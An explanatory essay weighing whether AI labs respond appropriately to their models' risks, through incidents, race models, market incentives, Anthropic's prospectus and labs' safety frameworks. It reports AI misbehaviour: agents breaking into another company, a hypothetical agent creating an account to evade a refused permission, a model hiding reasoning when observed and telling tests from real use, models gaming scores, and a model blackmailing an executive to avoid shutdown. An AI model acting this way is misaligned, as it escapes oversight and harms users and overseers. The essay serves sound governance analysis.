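# Whether AI labs will respond appropriately to the risks created by their own systems

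## What would count as an appropriate response, and how can it be judged?

An AI lab is a company that trains frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best-known labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The public uses their models as chatbots and, increasingly, as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. Labs find dangers in their models, sometimes cause them, and mostly decide for themselves how to respond. Critics and defenders of the labs disagree about how well they do this. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it is about what counts as an appropriate response.

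### The dangers, and where a lab can act

Misuse means using a model to cause harm, such as by breaking into computers or making a biological weapon. A model can also harm its own users, for example when a chatbot reinforces a delusion. In a loss-of-control incident, an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set, without anyone directing it to or intending the harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, counts misuse and loss of control among the serious risks of AI.

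Loss of control can vary widely in severity. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. By Amodei's account, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. At the severe end, Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, cites a warning from the International AI Safety Report about AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

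A lab can act at several points. During training, it can change what the model learns, slow down or stop. It can also act during internal deployment, when it uses a model for its own work, often to help build the next model, before or without public release. It can delay, restrict or refuse the release, and after an incident it can contain the damage, warn people and repair the cause. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as limits on access, monitoring, or security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). The early points matter more than public argument about releases suggests. Luisa Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that safety checkpoints usually apply once a model is already close to dangerous. By then, hackers could steal it, or it could try to escape.

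### A yardstick with five parts

At any of these points, an appropriate response has five parts.

- Noticing: the lab finds the danger before outsiders do.
- Telling: the lab promptly informs the people whom the danger affects. The wait between the incident, or its discovery, and the telling is the disclosure lag.
- Proportion: the effort matches the harm that could follow, which may be far larger than the harm so far.
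- Stopping: where the necessary safeguards are missing, the lab halts training, use or release until it has them.
- Repair: the lab changes its practice so that the failure does not recur.

Suppose a lab called Larch sells an agent that manages office email. In March, a Larch engineer reading logs for another reason notices that when the system refused the agent access to an archive, the agent created a second account with wider permissions and carried on. The same thing has happened at eleven customers, so far without damage.

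Larch meets the standard for noticing, though by luck. If it writes to the eleven customers that week, it also meets the standard for telling. If it waits until June and mentions the episode in a system card, the report on abilities, tests and risks that a lab publishes with a model, those customers are left with a security hole for three months. Disabling account creation for everyone would bring some angry phone calls but is proportionate. Rewording the agent's instructions is too little, since the agent has already got round one limit. Larch also plans to release a stronger version in April and has no automatic way to detect such accounts, so the release should wait. Deleting the eleven accounts deals only with those instances, whereas repair would require permissions that the agent cannot alter and a test for this behaviour on every later version.

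Proportion is the hardest part to apply because it requires judging harm that has not happened. In Amodei's view, a swarm of agents with the same faults as those in the Hugging Face break-in but greater capability could have caused a catastrophe. He thinks that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is the forecast of one expert with a stake in the matter, and a lab that rejects it will think a smaller response proportionate. But a lab that looked only at the actual damage would learn very little from near misses.

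### Willingness and ability

Larch's engineer got lucky, and real labs cannot count on luck. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) that OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and detected this only after the Hugging Face break-in. Such a failure doesn't necessarily show bad will, because a lab can be willing to respond well without being able to. Willingness means being ready to make the sacrifices the right response requires, and ability means having the tools to detect, understand and fix a fault.

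Current methods for detecting warning signs are weak. Rodriguez reports that safety testers found OpenAI's model Astra could distinguish tests from real use around half the time, so good behaviour in a test may not predict good behaviour in real use. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it, which made the other main method of checking, reading a model's reasoning, less effective. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superhuman AI to be lethal, goes further. It claims that developers have "no reliable way to spot early warning signs", and that training away visibly dangerous thoughts can hide them instead of removing them.

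Methods for fixing misbehaving models are no better. Paul Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and on the committee that governs safety practices across OpenAI. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues, according to the introduction to his lectures, that current training produces models that increasingly cheat to get high scores, that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly, and that none of the proposed fixes is reliable yet.

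Competition makes it hard to tell whether a lab is unwilling to respond appropriately or unable to. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter, which thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier. According to Hunt, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. Because his willingness is conditional, nobody can test it until the condition is met.

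Inability excuses a lab more for missing a fault than for ignoring one. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that methods for managing AI risk were so immature that companies should adopt rough rules early and revise them often, and that critics should focus less on how polished the rules are than on how often they improve. That is a fair defence of a lab that notices and repairs faults imperfectly. It does not excuse a failure to stop, because a lab can recognise without advanced tools that it has no adequate way to test a system. Rodriguez says that the testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. On that account, the release raises a question about OpenAI's willingness to stop as well as its ability to assess the system.

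### Appropriate for whom?

A lab's directors can judge a response by what is best for the company. Every week of delay lets rivals release something better and win over customers, investors and researchers, as Rodriguez notes. Working out what is best for society means also counting the effects on outsiders, who bear much of the harm from a bad model and enjoy much of the benefit from a good one. A precautionary standard is for cases where nobody can estimate these harms and benefits. The Irish Times' *'I told you so' will be too late* (2026) argues that slowing down is rational when risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain. For Larch, a quiet fix might be best for the company and a prompt letter best for its customers, while precaution might mean taking the agent off the market until someone can explain what it did.

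Precaution has downsides too. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper, treats AI as a tool that people can keep under control and whose effects will spread over decades. If that is right, drastic measures against uncontrollable AI would make matters much worse, and society would do better to build resilience. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan, takes a position in between. It argues that governments should now prepare the means to slow AI development, choosing steps that would do little harm if the risks prove overblown.

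Three fuller views compete over what labs ought to do.

Amodei defends building powerful AI carefully. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and guard their models and on whether they hold one back when something looks wrong. He argues that abstaining would not remove the danger, because many other actors, including some authoritarian states, can build powerful AI. A careful lab at the front can lead the others to be more careful too, which he calls a "race to the top". His favourite example is recruitment. He asks new staff to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. In 2026 he added that the field must now practise pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability growth so that safety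 work can keep up. He still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Amodei concedes that this influence works best for a lab in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the field. The promise to stop is a larger problem. In reply to the essay, thezvi objected that Amodei never explains how he would find out that building safely was impossible. This objection is strong because detection methods are weak.

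The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the case against delay in its starkest form. Some 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might cure most of what kills them. Waiting is therefore dangerous too, and he compares the choice to risky surgery for a patient whose heart disease will otherwise prove fatal. Suppose that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that success would cut their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it still lengthens the average life when

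(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below roughly 97%. The huge prize drives the result. If success added only 20 years, the same arithmetic would put the limit at one third. And once waiting can make the technology safer, Bostrom's model often recommends some delay, typically a few years at most unless the starting risk is very high and safety progress sluggish. For many settings the best course is to reach the capability fast and pause briefly before full deployment.

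The calculation counts only people who are alive today. Bostrom notes that very long delays can be best if future generations count as well, and in the online discussion of the paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he declined to endorse counting only living people as his view all things considered. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* adds that existing AI could feed years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today. A pause would therefore sacrifice less, though those gains would not replace a cure for ageing. The argument also concerns when superintelligence arrives, so it does not justify a lab releasing a faulty product to save three weeks.

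The remaining view is that only a halt would be adequate. MIRI argues that engineers grow modern models rather than design them, and can shape a model's behaviour without knowing its underlying goals. Labs fix today's systems by trial and error, but if a system is more capable than its makers, they may have no chance to correct the first serious error. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene aggressively. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a global moratorium on frontier AI until the field has justified confidence that it can continue without catastrophic risk, which could take decades. Andrea Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, says that slowing down would do nothing about the threat. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, responds to the worry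 that a halt might last too long by arguing that humanity is unlikely to forget about such a good technology, and that the stakes of regulating too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating too little.

Supporters of a halt disagree about what a single lab should do. The essayist Scott Alexander wants a global pause but opposes telling safety-minded labs to stop alone, because their influence would be lost if others kept racing. thezvi, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

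These camps disagree about more than how likely extinction is. A 92% chance of extinction would fit MIRI's estimate and still pass Bostrom's simplest test; there they disagree about whose lives count and how much safer waiting would make us. Amodei and MIRI disagree about whether people can learn to control much stronger models by studying today's. Amodei calls current models a gold mine of insight, whereas MIRI expects many of the decisive problems to appear only at higher capability. Nobody in this dispute defends a lab that misses dangers, hides them or repeats them, but they disagree about what response is proportionate and when a lab should stop.

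### Why the evidence is hard to read

Much of what outsiders know about dangers inside the labs comes from the labs themselves. In one test, an Anthropic model blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that this is public because Anthropic disclosed it. Amodei says, in an earlier essay quoted by Glenn Lockwood, that Anthropic publicises especially worrying behaviour more prominently. A lab that never ran such a test, or ran it and didn't disclose the result, would appear to have a better record. Because of this disclosure bias, the number of known failures reflects a lab's candour as well as the danger, and ranking labs by that number would reward those that disclose less.

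According to thezvi, who has read many of the labs' published reports, they often reveal facts that are embarrassing for the labs or very alarming. He also thinks any lab could game such reports if it wanted to. A lab therefore deserves some credit for candour, but readers can't tell from its published reports what it left out.

Motives are just as hard to judge. The Irish Times lists suspicions that the labs called for a slowdown to escape a ruinously expensive race, form a cosy cartel or forestall outside regulation. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, found that some readers took Amodei's September essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market flotation, while others thought it nowhere near enough. The labs' statements are consistent with all of these interpretations. Embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a lab with access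 close to an employee's, could provide evidence beyond those statements. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that such evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims. According to thezvi, labs have so far granted less access than they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

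It helps to judge a lab's promises, policies and actions separately. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a lab to keep, and making one requires little of the lab at the time. A safety framework is more specific. It is a lab's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it must do when a model becomes dangerous. But Rodriguez observes that each company sets its own thresholds, evaluates its own models and can change the thresholds whenever it likes. An action that takes money or time is stronger evidence, provided someone outside the lab can confirm it.

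Amodei's second essay shows the difference. He proposed strict federal legislation and promised to make advocating for it one of his top priorities. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay is a sacrifice, though the lab itself is the source for it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quoted Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, who called the essay very good but said that Anthropic had so far backed exactly one federal bill, which did none of what the essay describes. Bullock predicted that the company would continue to oppose strong safety laws. He said this could be tested by writing the bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic publicly supports it.

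## Does it pay a lab to be careful?

How reliable a lab's promises are depends partly on how much it costs the lab to keep them. In economics, a negative externality is a harm that a business imposes on outsiders without paying for it. AI labs create a large one, because a lab that releases a model early collects the revenue, while much of the harm from a faulty model falls on people who never bought it.

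Suppose that Larch, the imaginary maker of email agents, can release its new version now or spend a month fixing a flaw. The delay would cost it $10 million in sales. Releasing now creates a 1% chance of a security breach that would do $5 billion of damage, of which Larch itself would lose $200 million through lawsuits and departing customers. Larch's expected loss from the breach is therefore $2 million, so it is $8 million better off releasing now. But the expected loss to everyone is $50 million, five times the cost of the delay. Larch has a financial reason to wait only if it expects to bear more than a fifth of the damage.

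A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so it bears only a small share of the losses from a large enough disaster. Externalities can also lead a lab to delay too long. If the delay keeps a useful product from people who need it, Larch ignores most of that loss too.

### A model of the race

Competition gives labs a further reason to skimp on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to examine the size of this effect. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

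A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster. When μ is large, ability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position, choose the same *s* and win with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

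*se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*ne*).

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the full solution is *s* = min(1, μ/(*ne*)), as in the paper. It is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If two teams start at 0.8 and one cuts its safety by 0.01, that team gains about 0.008 and loses 0.005. Because the gain is larger than the loss, both teams keep cutting until they reach 0.5. With five teams, the same cut loses a team only 0.002, because each expects to win just one time in five, so they keep cutting until they reach 0.2.

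The teams do badly even by their own measure. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, gives a payoff formula under which each team can expect *s*/*n* when *e* = 1. With two teams, each can expect 0.25, compared with 0.5 under full safety. With five, each can expect 0.04 instead of 0.2. The model leaves out the public, so any harm to outsiders would add to these losses.

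Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes bigger risks when it is weak. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows: with a lead of Δ over the runner-up, its safety level is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

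| Teams | Enmity *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. In contrast to the 2013 result, which seems to favor secrecy, hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to sustain a slower pace. The results probably differ because the teams in the 2013 model choose once and cannot make a deal. Firms that are trying to go slowly together each need to see whether the other is cheating.

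### How well the model fits real labs

The alarming figures depend on high enmity, and a lab whose leaders expect a disaster to kill them should have very little. Suppose they value winning at 100, a rival's safe win at 90 and their own death at −900. On a scale where winning is 1 and disaster is 0, the rival's win is worth 0.99, so *e* is 0.01. Five such teams choose complete safety if they don't know any team's capability, including their own. But the formulas still give a 2.5% risk of disaster when all capabilities are public and 20% when each team knows only its own. Fudenberg and Koh's result fits this pattern, because low risk sustains perpetual racing in their model but high risk rules it out.

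So the model predicts that labs will skimp most on safety when a disaster would do them little harm, or when their leaders don't believe in the danger. A break-in at another company would do the lab little harm. Human extinction would destroy the lab too, so its leaders' beliefs about that risk matter more than its finances. The model also assumes that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. In practice they have to guess, and the lab that most underestimates the risk will skimp most and is more likely to finish first.

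Other models make different assumptions about who is harmed. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careless teams move faster and save the cost of precautions, but they alone bear the risk of a setback, so each team has a selfish reason to be careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if a catastrophe would hit every player equally and coming second is a serious loss, the prospect of catastrophe doesn't affect any player's choice, and they race however large the catastrophe would be. That conclusion holds only if players think the catastrophe is about as likely whether or not they join the race. A lab that thinks its own carelessness adds to the danger has a reason to hold back.

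Armstrong's race also has a single winner, whereas several labs now sell similar models and the runner-up still earns a great deal. That should lower enmity, but expectations about self-improving AI may raise it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. A lab that believes this has much more to fear from coming second.

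*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put participants in a game where unsafe development was faster. They responded to their opponent's last move and to their own position, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. People playing a game don't have lawyers and customers to worry about, as labs do, but the result suggests watching whichever lab is behind, and that can change within months. By thezvi's account, Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026 and was ahead again by the time it filed its prospectus.

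### When care is rational

Each of Armstrong's teams takes its rivals' choices as given. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to applying this assumption to the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It argues that racing may not serve the racer's own interest, because racing makes opponents more likely to race and the prize may be smaller than it looks.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out when a company does well to be careful although it cannot be sure of its rivals. Let *p* be the probability that a rival is careful. Let A be the lab's payoff if both are careful, B if it alone is careful, C if it alone skimps, and D if both skimp. Care is rational when

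*p*A + (1 − *p*)B > *p*C + (1 − *p*)D.

Each of the five conditions changes one term. Trust between labs raises *p*, the chance a lab gives to its rival being careful. A larger benefit from shared care raises A, and protection for a lab that is careful alone raises B. A smaller reward for skimping while the rival is careful lowers C, and a worse outcome when both skimp lowers D. With payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 for A to D, a lab does better by skimping whatever its rival does. If customers leave careless labs and C falls from 4 to 2, a lab does better by being careful as long as it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful.

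### Customers, recruits, insurers and regulators

Customers are the most likely source of such a change. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) cites Amodei's view that building safe AI also brings commercial success, because businesses want models they can easily control and understand. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this effect in a race model. Teams share the market in proportion to their speed, but a careless team earns nothing if it is caught. Suppose skimping on safety doubles a team's speed, and ignore the cost of precautions and the prize for finishing. Against a careful rival, a careless team that isn't caught gets two thirds of the market instead of half. If the chance of being caught is *q*, its expected share is (1 − *q*) × 2/3, which is less than half when *q* is above one quarter.

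That chance depends heavily on the kind of danger. Customers soon notice an agent that deletes their files, but they seldom see what happens during training or internal deployment, and they have less reason to care about a weakness that threatens someone else.

Some customers also punish restraint. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or give up purchases. A few buyers have a great deal of influence because two customers without long-term contracts supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 (Los Angeles Times,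 2026, *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*).

Recruits may notice more about how careful a lab is than customers do, since they talk to people inside. newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek account of the prospectus, reports that Anthropic's founders present its mission as a competitive advantage in attracting talent, but also warn that competitive pressure could pull the company away from that mission. According to The State of AI, the researcher Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic for its safety reputation and later said that its safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. A reputation for care therefore helps a lab hire, but doesn't guarantee that new staff will get the time they need.

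Insurers could reward care by charging careful labs less, but only for losses they can cover. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry. Insurance therefore gives labs the least incentive to prevent the incidents that would do the most harm to others.

Fear of regulation works differently, because one lab's accident can bring new rules for all of them. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could cause a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", even if its own models did no harm, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This gives a lab a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but a weaker reason to be careful itself, since it bears only part of the consequences of its own accidents and cannot prevent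 theirs.

### The race to the top

Amodei's "race to the top", in which rivals copy a careful lab's practices, depends on these rewards. In Armstrong's terms, a practice that wins staff or customers no longer slows the team down, so the team gains nothing by dropping it. At Anthropic's stock-market debut, Amodei said the goal was to make the industry better "regardless of whether Anthropic is winning or losing" (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

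The mechanism is plausible for practices that outsiders can see and that cost little, but much less so for a long delay, which gives rivals time to take the customers. Anthropic seems to accept this in its own filing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warns there that other companies may not adopt similar safety measures. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but otherwise treats pacing as something the whole industry must do together. Its six-week training delay is a brief exception.

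### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's accounts show how much a lab can have at stake. Its revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), citing the amended filing, reports revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $16.96 billion in the third quarter. The company still went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to short-term purchases of computing power.

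Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Some $69.8 billion of this falls due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. Most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its costs are fixed, and the company has warned that slow growth could therefore strain its finances, according to NDTV Profit. However, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its initial public offering (IPO) in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It could pay for a delay of some months, but the contracts it has signed make sense only if it keeps growing fast.

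Anthropic's legal form gives it some room to be careful. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of responsible AI development. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board, so outside shareholders cannot force the founders to hurry. However, thezvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The structure lets Anthropic's leaders put care ahead of profit, but whether they do so is mostly up to them.

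Much of the prospectus describes how carelessness could damage the business. Anthropic says its models might improve so fast that it cannot put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News. Anthropic has a commercial reason to test early, because it may discover some abilities only after releasing a model and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense", according to a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

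Using its own models internally also puts the lab itself at risk. The models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. Nolan quotes the warning that misbehaving models could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into future models. The lab would be the first to be harmed, so it has an unusually direct interest in being careful. But the damage may be hard to see, and internal use also speeds up the research that thezvi says the business plan depends on.

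Anthropic is less forthcoming about spending. In a draft of the prospectus, it called safety work "resource-intensive" and said the returns were unclear, but gave no figure, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. It had said elsewhere that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. That figure covers only one week and leaves out staff time, so it can't show whether the company spends too little. The externality would lead us to expect unclear returns, though, because most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to people who aren't shareholders.

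### Are the warnings good for business?

Some critics think labs warn about AI because the warnings are good for business. Saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. Fortune (2026) pointed out in June that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. The State of AI argues that warning about the technology while building it faster has been commercially useful, because Anthropic's willingness to name the danger is part of its brand.

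The State of AI partly answers this question. A company is legally liable for what it says in a prospectus, and its readers are deciding whether to buy shares, so being candid about risks can put them off. Anthropic devoted 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages to risks, and the investment analyst Trevor Noren told the Los Angeles Times that small investors had every reason to question whether a company with misbehaving models could grow.

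This reply is weaker than it looks, because a company that lists a danger in its prospectus protects itself against later claims that it hid it. The IPO specialist Jay Ritter says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. Investors weren't put off either, since Anthropic's shares rose by about a third on their first day.

Two other points count more strongly against the charge. Armstrong and colleagues published their model in 2013, eight years before Anthropic existed, so the worry about a careless race did not begin as Anthropic's marketing. And thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, thinks it plays down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and presents Anthropic as much like a normal company as it can. If fear sold shares, the company would have had good reason to emphasize the risk.

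Even a profitable warning can be true. The charge is stronger against the remedies a lab recommends, because a lab that calls for everyone to slow down gives up nothing until the others agree. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to "either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That promise does not depend on what rivals do, whereas the pacing in the prospectus does, as thezvi reads it.

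## What do the labs' own safety rules oblige them to do?

Amodei promised to take as long as necessary, but Anthropic decides when it is confident enough. Labs write safety frameworks to settle such questions in advance, before a launch is near and money is at stake. Anthropic was the first company to publish one, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research centre GovAI. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major US labs promised world leaders that they would maintain and follow such frameworks, as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

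### From a danger to a decision

Suppose that Larch, the imaginary maker of email agents, writes a framework. It first identifies the danger that the agent might give itself access its owner has refused. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which Larch must add stronger safeguards. Larch sets this at getting around an access limit in more than 1 of 100 attempts. When Larch tests the new version, it succeeds in 4 of 100 attempts, which is over the threshold. Larch must now add safeguards, such as permissions the agent cannot change, and show that they work before releasing it.

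METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, describes what real frameworks share in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The elements include a timetable for testing and a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability emerges before the safeguards are ready. Labs also say they intend to test in a way that doesn't underestimate the model. A weak test makes any model look safe. If Larch gave its agent only a minute per attempt, the agent might never succeed, and Larch would then not have to add any safeguards.

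Like a real lab, Larch assesses its own work and can rewrite the framework next month. Most of the dangers real labs test for are also much harder to measure.

### The rules compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two can differ widely. One threshold covers AI that could replace the few world-class experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic recommends that developers of such AI have security good enough to defeat even well-funded attackers. Its own promise is to apply protections at least as strong as its present ones to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers. The company says it cannot commit to meeting the industry standard on its own.

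OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, one clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk does not rise.

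Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also set their own thresholds. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes Google DeepMind's rule that internal councils approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. Meta once promised to pause development if a model approached certain danger levels. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Axios reports that reviewers for the AI Safety Index, which grades labs, concluded that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all weakened or dropped such promises.

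| Lab | Threshold | What the lab must do | Exception or discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as the present ones, including automatic filters and access controls | Anthropic gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting |
| Anthropic | AI could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or dramatically speeds up AI progress | Complete listed projects on security, monitoring and alignment, and publish an externally reviewed risk report | A firm duty to delay depends on what rivals are doing |
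| OpenAI | High | Have safeguards before release | OpenAI may adjust the requirements after a rival's unsafe release |
| OpenAI | Critical | Have safeguards during development as well as before release | The same clause on rivals |
| Google DeepMind | Alert thresholds | Prepare a response plan for internal approval, and test again after a material gain in performance | Google decides whether its existing tests cover an update |
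| Meta | Specified danger levels | Pause development, under its earlier rules | Meta has weakened or dropped the pause, according to the reviewers cited by Axios |
| xAI | A model lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty | Do not release it | xAI exempted a coding model, according to Gallagher |

### How the duty to pause weakened

Gallagher describes Anthropic's original policy as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic would put a certain safeguard in place or pause. The first version of OpenAI's policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), also tied development and release to test results, though OpenAI called it a "living document". According to the commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI was to run the tests at least every time effective training compute doubled. Effective compute is the computing power used for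 training, adjusted for improvements in method.

Anthropic loosened its testing rules before it changed its promise to pause. In October 2024, it extended the longest interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter cycle had left staff too little time to improve the tests. It also stopped specifying the tests in advance. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help would no longer trigger stronger safeguards automatically, only more evaluation and faster preparation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 kept the central rule that the company could deploy a model only if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold or the stronger safeguards were in place.

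OpenAI's April 2025 revision went further. It no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, and it added the clause on competitors.

The clause's condition that overall risk must not rise makes some sense for misuse. If a rival's model already gives weapon instructions to anyone who asks, a second model that does the same may add little danger. The condition makes much less sense for loss of control, because each badly controlled model can do damage of its own. OpenAI also decides for itself whether overall risk has risen.

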